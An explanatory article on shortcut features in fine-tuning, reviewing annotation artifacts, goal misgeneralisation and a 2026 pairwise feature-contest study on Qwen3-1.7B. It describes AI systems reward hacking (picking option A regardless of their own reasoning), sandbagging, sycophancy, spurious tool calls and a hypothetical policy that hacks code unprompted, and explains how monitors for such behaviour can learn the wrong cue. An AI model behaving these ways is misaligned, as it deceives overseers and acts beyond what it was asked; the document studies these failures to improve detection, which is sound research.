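# Shortcut features in fine-tuning: which cue a model learns when several fit the labels, and whether other model families learn the same one

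## What a shortcut feature is and why training data can fail to rule it out

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that a machine-learning model relies on instead of the property its trainer intended it to use. The shortcut works on the training data because the two properties occur together there, but it fails on inputs that have only one of them.

Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier to tell computer code from prose, but all the code examples have Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. Two rules now fit every label, one that separates code from prose and one that separates Spanish from English. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions on the training examples are from the correct labels. Both rules give the same answer on every training example, so they have the same loss, whatever formula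 the developer uses to compute it. A loss near zero is therefore evidence that the model has found a rule that fits the examples, but it doesn't show which one. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, and neither does the usual precaution of setting aside a random tenth of the examples as a test, because the code in that tenth is Spanish too. To tell the rules apart, the developer would need Spanish prose or code with English comments and variable names.

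In practice, fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, on this kind of data produces a classifier that sorts text by language. It puts Spanish prose in the code class and English code in the prose class.

### The vocabulary

A feature here is any property that a text can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing source code, sounding confident, or making a false claim. The intended feature is the one the trainer wants the model to respond to. A shortcut feature is a correlated property that the model responds to instead. Its correlation with the label is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general.

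Whether Spanish counts as a shortcut depends on the task. If a developer trained a language detector on the same files, code would be the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt and partner institutes, makes this point with photographs of land birds and water birds. It also traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when water birds spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the water-bird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The correlation between Spanish and code is of this second kind.

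In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, called its pretraining corpus. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A researcher can instead train a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. This takes less computation than fine-tuning and leaves the model unchanged. A tokeniser cuts text into short pieces before the model processes it, and different tokenisers cut the same sentence differently. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokeniser and most of their pretraining data, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

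### How the problem got its name

In the late 2010s, language researchers found shortcuts in the datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and their word choices made those labels easier to guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI, it got about 53% right. Workers who had to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody" and "never". The word "cat" was also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs used to build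 SNLI showed dogs.

Three strong models of the time did much worse on the examples that this crude classifier got wrong. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI overall and 72.7% on those examples. The gap is suggestive, but the examples may also be harder for other reasons.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that includes examples on which suspected shortcuts give the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any sentence that uses only its words. By that rule, "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge". Four models that did well on MultiNLI's own test mostly scored under 10% on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, although chance is 50%. They did this badly even though the training data included 261 examples that contradicted the word-overlap rule, against 2,158 that supported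 it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups failures like these under the name "shortcut learning". Its examples include image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. In a toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons in images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller, but a plain, fully connected network learns location.

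Which rule a network learns depends on the network as well as on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same operations at every position in an image. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, therefore goes too far in concluding that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one valid rule over the other, although the data alone give no such reason.

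### What pretraining changed

Three of the four models that failed HANS had been trained only on the inference data. The fourth, Google's BERT, had been pretrained first. Other researchers had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to identify the subject. Yet it scored 0% on the pairs that swapped the judge and the lawyer. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information it needed, and that the training data had not made clear how that information applied to the task.

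A network that starts from random weights has to learn a feature before it can use it, so it may come to rely on a shortcut because the intended feature never forms. A large pretrained model already represents language, tone, topic and much else when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning mostly selects among existing features.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested separately whether a model represents a feature and whether it uses that feature. They pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Control tasks with unambiguous labels tested whether a model represented a given feature at all. In the ambiguous tasks, a grammatical feature (such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing") and a surface feature (such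 as whether the sentence contains "the") both fitted every training label. Models with little pretraining passed many of the grammatical controls but still used the surface feature in the ambiguous tasks. Only the public version favoured the grammatical features with any regularity. A model can therefore represent the intended feature well without using it, so finding that feature in the base model with a probe does not establish whether the model will use it after fine-tuning.

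Saying that fine-tuning "selects" a pretrained feature is a simplification, though. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to work out on paper. Fine-tuning in these networks can ignore the pretrained features, reuse them as they are, or reuse and refine them, depending on the size of the starting weights and how that size is spread across the layers. Selection is probably the right description for a contrast as plain as Spanish against English, but it is less clear how much of the feature the pretrained model already has for something like whether a passage contains a lie.

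### Where a shortcut would do damage

If a classifier is meant to detect code but learns to detect language instead, that is a nuisance. The same kind of mistake matters more when the classifier is meant to catch an AI system misbehaving.

A developer might train a sycophancy detector on replies from its own model that tell users what they want to hear. Suppose that, through some quirk of its earlier training, this model rarely flatters people unless it can tell that they are looking for validation. If every positive example then contains a validation-seeking user, the detector may learn to recognise the user instead of the flattery. Once deployed, such a detector would miss the rarer cases in which the model flatters somebody else.

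Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. There may be no natural examples to collect, so the developer has to create them, perhaps with a pipeline of prompts and edits, and then train a probe to tell them from ordinary transcripts. The probe may learn to detect traces of the pipeline instead of sandbagging. It would then score well on a test set from the same pipeline but miss cases where the model sandbags on its own.

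The last case concerns a policy, a model trained to act and not just to label. Suppose developers train it to hack its way through a task whenever the prompt tells it to, but that instruction appears only in cybersecurity challenges. The rules "hack when told to" and "hack when this looks like a security challenge" fit the training equally well. A model that learned the second rule might attack any code that looks vulnerable, even without an instruction.

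These three cases are hypothetical, but nothing in them is unusual. Unnoticed correlations do occur in real fine-tuning data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports one in the published data behind the model Tulu 3, where answers to maths questions tend to include the phrase "I hope it is correct".

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closely related to the hacking case. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train an agent that could search the web or run Python. Every factual question in the training set, but no maths question, included a line imitating a web-index reference. When the researchers added the same line to school maths problems, for which a web search is useless, the share of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed (84.4% without the line,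 83.0% with it) because the agent could ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen almost no sign of the change. Similar cues for the Python tool had little effect, which Yang and colleagues connect to the agent's lack of progress on the maths problems where those cues appeared.

### A wrong label and a wrong goal

When a policy rather than a classifier learns the unintended rule, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

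The reward in that experiment was correct throughout, so the failure differs from goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the developer setting a goal that is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the underlying condition: a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. The Spanish-code example has the same ambiguity, but with labels instead of rewards.

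In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralization only if the model is still capable of the intended task there and its behaviour fits some other task instead. An agent that gets stuck in a corner doesn't qualify. In one example that does, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. When then given "6 + 2", which has no variables, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

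Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, let alone to want anything. Learning a wrong classifier and learning a wrong goal are therefore more alike than the terms suggest. Both can result from the same ambiguity in the data, and they differ mostly in what the output does. A sycophancy detector that has learned the wrong feature produces wrong labels, and the harm depends on how people use them, whereas the hacking policy takes actions itself. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

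Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. On a test with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some of the models could evidently still do the maths, because they wrote reasoning that reached the right number and then picked A. It is uncertain how often this happened. For Qwen2.5-3B, a check that extracted the final number gave a rate of 19%, while a second language model acting as judge gave 66%.

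### Which feature won, and would another model have chosen it?

Anyone who trains on ambiguous data has to find out which feature the model learned and whether a different base model would have learned the same one from the same examples. The training loss does not identify the learned feature.

There is some reason to doubt that other model families learn the same shortcut. In the option-A experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same reward that made Llama 3.1-8B collapse. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports a similar split between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which received ambiguous examples in the prompt with no change to their weights. Both versions relied on sentiment when the other cue was something like sentence length. On pairs of sentences, the plain version tended to use shallow cues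 such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning.

If different models usually learn the same feature, a developer can test a dataset once on a small, cheap model and apply the result to a large one. Otherwise, each new base model needs its own test, because it may learn a shortcut from data that was harmless with last year's model.

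## Building a contest between two features

To find out which of two features a model relies on, researchers train it on data in which both features predict the label equally well, then test it on texts in which the features predict different labels. The winner of this labelling contest is the feature that the model's answers follow.

### The four cells

The experimenter chooses two features that a text can have or lack, such as being in Spanish and containing code, and writes texts for all four combinations. These combinations form a two-by-two table called a confounded grid. The experimenter trains the model on two diagonally opposite cells, where either feature alone predicts the label, and holds out the other two cells for testing.

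| | Contains code | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Held out: X if the model follows language, Y if it follows code |
| English | Held out: Y if the model follows language, X if it follows code | Training, label Y |

The test needs both held-out cells, Spanish prose and English code, because the trained model may be biased towards answering X whatever the text. That bias would look like a preference for language if the test used only Spanish prose, and like a preference for code if it used only English code. Averaging over the two cells cancels the bias, so a model that always answers X counts as following neither feature.

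The experimenter can also train with the pairing reversed, putting English code in one class and Spanish prose in the other. If the model still classifies by language, that preference did not depend on which language was paired with code. Usually the model learns the same feature either way, though for a few pairs of features, reversing the pairing changes which one it learns.

### Thirty-seven features, 1,326 contests

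A set of contests from 2026 used this procedure on 37 features, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B, the same small model that sorted code and prose by language.

| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and mechanical | 4 | source code, exact numbers, frequent negation |
| Style and voice | 11 | Spanish, jargon, hedging, emotional tone |
| Discourse and structure | 6 | questions, instructions, storytelling, arguing for a thesis |
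| Content and behaviour | 7 | false claims, harmful advice, sycophancy, refusal |
| Triggers | 9 | one planted word, a random string, all capitals, leetspeak (digits in place of letters) |

The groups are only for convenience. Language models sorted the features into them, which may be why Spanish is classed as a style. The 37 features make 666 pairs, of which 663 form a grid with four valid cells. Running each of these 663 pairs in both orientations gives 1,326 contests.

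The definitions of the features matter more than the groups. A passage counts as deceptive if it contains at least one clearly false factual claim, regardless of how accurate the rest is or how confident it sounds. Deception can therefore be confined to one sentence, while Spanish affects nearly every word and the planted word "walnut" appears once. A contest between Spanish and deception may still be fair, since a lie in real data may also take up one sentence of an otherwise truthful answer. But the result applies only to deception as defined here, and a different definition might do better or worse.

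### What the controls guard against

Once the experimenter has arranged the two features, the main danger is that a third also fits the labels. If all the code passages were about sorting lists and all the prose was about cooking, for example, the model could learn topic instead. The experimenters therefore drew both classes from one pool of short subjects, such as how diet influences mood. Some features needed a special pool. For code against prose, every subject came from programming, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome, because a writer can explain these subjects in words or in code. For the medical feature, each subject had a medical and an everyday version, such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain.

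Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a passage on each subject with both required feature values. A short Python program added the features that have to be exact, such as leetspeak or the random string. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, then read each passage and judged each feature separately, using its written definition. This check catches passages that belong in a different cell of the grid. For example, if Haiku wrote an accurate passage when the cell called for a false one, that passage would be an accidental counterexample in the training data, favouring one of two features that are supposed to fit the labels equally well.

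The model reads the passage, then a question that gives two possible categories for it, X or Y, and answers with a single letter. Neither the question nor the letters hint at language, code or any other feature, so the wording doesn't favour either feature in the contest. The winning features stay largely the same when X and Y are replaced with M and N, or with yes and no.

The experimenters matched passage length in the held-out cells but not in the training cells, so length is only partly controlled. If the X passages in training happen to be longer, the model may learn that long passages are X. In two held-out cells of equal length, this rule would give the same mix of answers in both, which averages out to a tie between the features. Length therefore can't make the model appear to prefer one feature when it doesn't. It can still make a real preference harder to see, because a model that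 relies partly on length will follow both features less closely than it otherwise would.

The experimenters also checked whether incidental properties of the texts predicted which feature would win. Length scored 0.53, and topic and paragraph layout each scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only the words in the passages, ignoring their order, scored about 0.67. The experimenters attributed this to pairs such as Spanish and English, or code and prose, which use different vocabularies. That explanation is adequate for Spanish, since a different vocabulary is much of what makes a text Spanish. It is less satisfactory for harmful advice, where a model could react to alarming words without assessing the advice.

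### The weakness of generated text

Haiku wrote nearly all the text, so "hedged" in these contests means hedged the way Haiku hedges. If another pattern in Haiku's writing tends to accompany a feature, the classifier can learn that pattern instead. Sonnet's check would miss this because it covered only the two competing features.

An example appears in a variant of the experiment that exaggerated the lies until every sentence was false. A false passage about how muscles grow gives a number in about half of its sentences (muscles harden after seven days, adults are born with twelve of them). The truthful passage shown beside it, about why lemons taste sour, has no numbers. Two passages are too few to establish a pattern, and the ordinary false passages are less exaggerated. But if the pattern is common, a model could appear to detect falsehood when it has learned to notice exact numbers.

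The experimenters checked the passages only by looking through some of them, which seemed reasonable, and they regard the data pipeline as their biggest concern. An AI system did much of the experimental work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. These problems seem unlikely to explain why Spanish beats code, because both are easy to verify and hard to write by accident. Results for less clear-cut features, such as sycophancy and hedging, are more doubtful.

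### Grammar against surface cues

An older design gives tighter control but less natural-sounding text. Warstadt and colleagues compared RoBERTa models with different amounts of pretraining using their own dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). It pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, which makes 20 contests. The grammatical features include whether the sentence has an adjective and whether its main verb ends in "-ing". The surface features are the sentence's length, whether it is in title case, whether it contains "the", whether it starts with "the", and whether "the" comes before "a".

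A program generates the sentences from templates, so they sound odd but contain exactly the intended features. In "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase", the main verb is "hated", and "destroying" is a decoy. A model that only looks for "-ing" somewhere in the sentence will misclassify it.

The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences. For features that depend on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test also uses different words, so a model can't do well by memorising a template or a word list. The Qwen3 contests are less demanding in this respect because their training and test passages come from the same pipeline.

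Warstadt and colleagues also used their single-feature control tasks to filter results, discarding those from any model that scored below 0.7 on the control for either competing feature (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They considered a feature based on antonyms but left it out after finding that only the public version of RoBERTa could learn it.

Without a control like this, it is hard to tell why a model learned one feature instead of the other. If Qwen3-1.7B learns the Spanish cue instead of the false-claim cue, it may recognise the falsehoods and not use them, or it may be too small to recognise them reliably. The published Qwen3 results include no single-feature control that would separate these explanations. Better training data could help in the first case, but in the second a developer may need a more capable model.

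Warstadt and colleagues scored each contest by correlating the model's answers with the grammatical labels on sentences where grammar and the surface cue disagreed. A score of 1 means that the model always followed grammar, and −1 means that it always followed the surface cue. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total. Results differed widely between cues, which the overall scores don't show, so models evidently don't favor a cue just because it is a surface feature. Most of the models preferred grammar to sentence length, even those with much less pretraining. Title case competed strongly with grammar, and the presence and position of "the" competed somewhat less strongly.

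Warstadt and colleagues also measured how strong a model's preference was. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples, sentences in which the two cues pointed to different labels and the grammatical cue was correct. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to grammar at between 0.1% and 0.3% counterexamples. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched. Without the counterexamples, all of these models would have counted as preferring surface cues.

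### Several cues at once

Both designs so far let two features compete. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) had up to four compete at once, using images. They named their method WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to examine how flexibly a person can change the rule for sorting cards.

In the main dataset of simple drawn objects, colour, size, shape and orientation each have three values. That makes 81 combinations, but the network trains on only three, one for each class, so all four features predict the class perfectly. The test mixes the values. A small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by its size, class 2 by its shape and class 3 by its colour, and the network's answer shows which feature it used. A network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% when colour determines the correct answers and 33.3%, which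 is chance, when any other feature does.

Colour won easily, with a score near 100%. In a convolutional network called ResNet20, size came next, then shape, then orientation. In the other two types of network, colour was so dominant that the remaining features stayed at chance and could not be ranked. Scimeca and colleagues therefore repeated the contest without colour. Size now came first, and the order of the others did not change. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. These orders were largely the same for all three types of network and varied little over ten random starts.

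In the face experiment, the networks classified new photographs like those they were trained on almost perfectly, but none of the three labelled features could account for this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled. A contest can thus reveal that an unlabelled cue is involved, although it can't identify the cue. This is a good reason to record how closely a model follows the winning feature as well as which feature won.

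Pairwise contests prevent one dominant feature from hiding the order of the rest, but they need far more training runs than a contest among many features. The Qwen3 set is better suited than MSGS to ranking features of every kind, because MSGS never tests two surface features or two grammatical features against each other. MSGS is better for isolating the effect of pretraining, because Warstadt and colleagues controlled the amount of pretraining text for most of the models. WCST-ML starts from random weights, so it shows which preferences appear without pretraining. Its results for colour and shape may have little bearing on a language model that already represents both features before fine-tuning.

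### Three classifiers for the same grid

The winner depends on the kind of classifier as well as on the texts. The Qwen3 contests compare three.

A full fine-tune is the most thorough option because it can change every weight in the model. The loss counts only the correct letter after the word "Answer:", so training raises that letter's probability. Fine-tuning can change how the model processes the passage, including which parts of it affect the answer.

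The other two are probes. One averages the base model's activations over every token of the passage and fits a linear classifier to the result. It uses the passage alone, without the question about X and Y. Averaging should favour features that run through the whole text. A single "walnut" in a long passage directly changes only a token or two, and although it can also influence later tokens, it may have little effect on the average.

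The other probe reads the activations at the decision token, the last token of the full prompt, just before the model answers. By then the model has processed both the passage and the question. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, may have brought a brief but distinctive cue to this token, while a feature that is obvious throughout the passage may leave little trace there.

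A developer who plans to deploy a probe should run the contest with that probe. Probes and fine-tuning often favour different features, so a probe may not predict which feature fine-tuning will favour. A developer who still uses one for that prediction, to save compute, should train it on the decision token rather than the passage average, because the decision token gives results closer to those of fine-tuning.

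## Scoring the contests and ranking the features

The Qwen3 experimenters scored each contest using the probabilities that the classifier gives to the two labels on held-out texts. This gives every contest a margin, whereas counting how many texts go each way would show which feature won but hardly distinguish a clear win from an overwhelming one. The margins are regular enough that one number per feature predicts most of them.

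### From probabilities to a margin

Just before it answers, the model assigns probabilities to the letters X and Y. The log-odds of X over Y are the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, ln(P(X)/P(Y)), measured in nats. The letters are equally likely at 0 nats, and Y is more likely when the value is negative. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so 5 nats means about 150 to 1 and 10 nats about 22,000 to 1.

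For each held-out text, the experimenter takes the log-odds of A's label over B's label, averages them within each cell, and then averages the two cells. The result is the feature difference:

D(A,B) = ½ × (log-odds for A's label in one held-out cell + log-odds for A's label in the other)

A positive value means that the classifier follows A, and a negative value means that it follows B.

The variant with exaggerated lies includes a contest between emotional tone and lying. The classifier put a gushing but truthful passage about the human skeleton in the emotional class at 10.4 nats. It put a flat passage about tides driven by clockwork engines under the Atlantic in the unemotional class at 5.6 nats, although every sentence in it was false. The classifier followed tone both times. If each passage were typical of its cell, the feature difference would be 8 nats in favour of tone.

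With log-odds, a fixed bias towards one letter cancels exactly, since a bias of 2 nats towards X adds 2 in one cell and subtracts 2 in the other. With probabilities, it doesn't cancel exactly, because they bunch up near 100%. The step from 99% to 99.99% is less than one percentage point but 4.6 nats in log-odds.

Averaging the two cells can hide a disagreement between them. A classifier that scores +12 nats in one cell and −2 in the other has a feature difference of +5, which looks like a clear win for A, even though the classifier follows A in only one cell. Such cases are probably uncommon in the Qwen3 contests, where the gap between the two cells had a median of 1.3 nats and a mean of 1.8. The experimenters tried to predict in which cell a classifier would follow the winning feature more strongly, but could not.

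### One number per feature

The 663 pairs of features give 663 differences. To summarise them, the experimenters gave each feature a strength, s, chosen so that

D(A,B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

They found the strengths by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors.

Suppose, in an invented example with three features, that A beats B by 8 nats, B beats C by 5, and A beats C by 12. When every pair has a measured difference and the strengths are set to add up to zero, each feature's strength is the sum of its differences against the others, divided by the number of features. A's strength is therefore (8 + 12)/3 = 6.67, B's is (−8 + 5)/3 = −1, and C's is (−12 − 5)/3 = −5.67.

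| Pair (invented) | Measured difference | Predicted from strengths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 | 6.67 − (−1) = 7.67 | 0.33 |
| B against C | 5 | −1 − (−5.67) = 4.67 | 0.33 |
| A against C | 12 | 6.67 − (−5.67) = 12.33 | −0.33 |

No three strengths fit these results exactly. A is 8 nats above B and B is 5 above C, so A should be 13 above C, but the measured difference is 12. Least squares spreads this 1-nat discrepancy evenly over the three pairs.

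Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) develop the general theory for rankings built from pairwise comparisons, such as viewers' ratings of films, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. They use the sum around a triangle, here 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, as the basic measure of inconsistency. If every pair has been compared and every triangle sums to zero, one score per item reproduces all the differences exactly. Otherwise some error remains. They argue that a ranking is incomplete without a measure of this error, because least squares will produce scores even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

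They also point out that a ranking can be reliable for items far apart even if it is unreliable for items close together. Diners may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. If the inconsistencies among text features are also limited to features close in rank, we can safely say that a feature near the top beats one near the bottom, but the order of the 12th and 13th means little.

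Predictions depend only on the gaps between strengths, so adding 100 to every strength would not change them. Zero is therefore not a threshold, and a strength of −1 does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Strengths also can't be compared directly across kinds of classifier. A 10-nat gap means something different for fine-tuning than for the probe, because decisive contests typically have gaps of 10 to 30 nats for fine-tuning and 5 to 20 for the probe.

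The scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A gap of 400 Elo points multiplies the expected odds by ten, which is 2.3 nats, so an 8-nat gap between features would be almost 1,400 Elo points. That is roughly the gap between Magnus Carlsen's record rating and an average club player's. Elo ratings have to be inferred from wins, draws and losses, whereas a labelling contest gives the margin directly.

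### How well the strengths predict

A formula with 37 adjustable numbers could fit its own data well and still predict poorly. The experimenters therefore left out each pair in turn, refitted the strengths on the others, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² on left-out pairs | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct winner on left-out pairs | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Transitive triplets | 98.4% | 99.7% |

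R² is the share of the variation in the measured differences that the predictions explain, with 1 being perfect. The strengths predict the wrong winner in about 50 of the 663 pairs for fine-tuning and about 23 for the probe. A triplet is transitive if A beats B, B beats C, and A also beats C. If coin flips decided each pair, three quarters of triplets would be transitive, so the figures in the last row are a little less impressive than they look, though still far above chance.

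High transitivity would not be enough to justify one number per feature. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) objects to Elo mainly because it assumes that log-odds add up along a chain of players, which doesn't follow from transitivity. The paper's counterexample also applies to features. Suppose A beats both B and C by 1 nat, while B beats C by 10 (again, invented numbers). These results are perfectly transitive, with A on top. But least squares gives A a strength of 0.67 and B a strength of 3, which wrongly predicts that B beats A, because B's huge win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

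The test on left-out pairs is therefore the better evidence, since it checks the sizes of the gaps as well as their order. In that test, the predictions for fine-tuning leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained. They are accurate enough to guess which feature wins, but a predicted margin of 6 nats is only a rough estimate. The relationship also bends slightly at large differences, especially for the probe, so the margins may have a practical ceiling that simple subtraction doesn't account for.

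The test measures how well the strengths predict the result of a new pairing between features that have each already been in about 35 other contests. It doesn't show that anyone could predict results for a feature that hasn't been in any. A developer who wants to rank a new feature, such as a quirk in how a contractor formats transcripts, would first have to run it against several of the ranked ones.

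### Which features are strong

Leetspeak and language rank near the top, and both affect almost every word of a passage. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's reference to being an AI rank near the bottom.

This ranking is bad news for anyone building monitors. If a developer's examples of lying also differ from the honest examples in language or emotional tone, the classifier will probably learn that difference instead. The ranking is less helpful for the hypothetical sycophancy detector that learns to recognise validation-seeking users, because the 37 features did not include "the user wants validation" or the traces left by an artificial data pipeline. Sycophancy's low position suggests that a detector would learn many other features in preference to it, but nobody has measured the strength of these particular ones.

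Fine-tuning and probing also rank the features differently. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.63; it compares only the order of the features, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Comparing the measured differences pair by pair gives a Pearson correlation of 0.52. How far a feature shifts the model's average activations accounts for most of the probe ranking but much less of the fine-tuning one.

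The two rankings agreed at 0.87 on the experimenters' first 21 features. Agreement fell when they added more triggers and safety-related features, where the two methods differ most. If they had stopped at 21, they could reasonably have concluded that a probe, which takes less compute, is a good substitute for a fine-tuning run. Any such agreement figure depends on which features are in the set, and the experimenters ran several other checks only on the original 21.

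### Asking in other ways

A ranking could depend on the particular question used, which asked about categories X and Y. To check this, the experimenters changed the label letters, let the model answer in its own words, and trained it to output a single number instead of a letter. The winning features stayed largely the same.

They also repeated the fine-tuning in a chat format, with the passage and question as the user's message and the label as the assistant's reply. The chat and plain versions had the same winner on 91 of 100 pairs, and their margins correlated at 0.91. Most of the nine disagreements were near ties or involved the planted random string, whose results were generally erratic. This check matters because developers usually fine-tune chat models in chat format.

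Another version put the ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Over 32 pairs, the resulting ranking of features correlated with the fine-tuning ranking at about 0.63. This is weak support, because the margins were about six times smaller than with fine-tuning and a model with 1.7 billion parameters can barely learn a classification task from examples in its prompt.

None of these checks replaces the passages, so any quirk in Haiku's writing affects every version of the question.

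### When reversing the pairing changes the winner

The formula has a single D for each pair of features, however the training data combines them, which is wrong for some pairs. The model learned mood when the experimenters trained it on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they trained it on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones.

Reversing the pairing also changed the winner between sycophancy and parenthetical asides, between sycophancy and hedging, and between arguing for a thesis and one of the planted strings. This effect appeared almost only in fine-tuning. The features in an affected pair usually had correlated activations in the model, but some pairs with correlated activations did not show the effect, and the experimenters found no rule that separated the two groups.

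In the data, the feature difference changes sign between the two orientations. Looking only at the average could hide this, because +6 nats in one orientation and −6 in the other average to zero, the same as a genuine tie. The average is also the wrong number for most practical purposes, because real training data comes in one orientation. If all the confident examples in a dataset are happy, the developer needs the result for that combination.

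### Near ties

When two features have almost equal strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changes which one the model learns. Even a clear result from one run may reverse in the next, so the experimenter has to train several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples).

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", with 80 seeds for each setting. The question examples fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the shortcut relies on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the shortcut.

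Most models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models trained on the same mix of data scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could describe either situation, but retraining helps only when each run learns one rule or the other, because a developer can then train several models and keep one that learned the right rule.

The same split appears outside grammar. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. The labels fitted both the rule that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the rule that they are properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, most networks fell into two groups, one that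 followed the counting rule and one that followed the nesting rule.

The number of layers, the random seed and weight decay (a setting that keeps a network's weights small) influenced which rule a network learned. Adding weight decay moved two-layer networks towards nesting but one- and three-layer networks towards counting. A near tie between text features might therefore also depend on training settings unrelated to the text.

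A third, smaller group of networks classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used that rule on the familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. In a labelling contest, a leftover rule like this could produce a feature difference near zero even though the two features are not close in strength.

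Both sets of experiments trained small networks from random weights, so chance affected the results more than it does when fine-tuning a pretrained model. But *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models still vary substantially between seeds, both in overall scores and in answers to individual test questions, on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks.

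### Runs that learn neither feature

In about 40% of the near-tie fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same label to nearly every text, with high confidence, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

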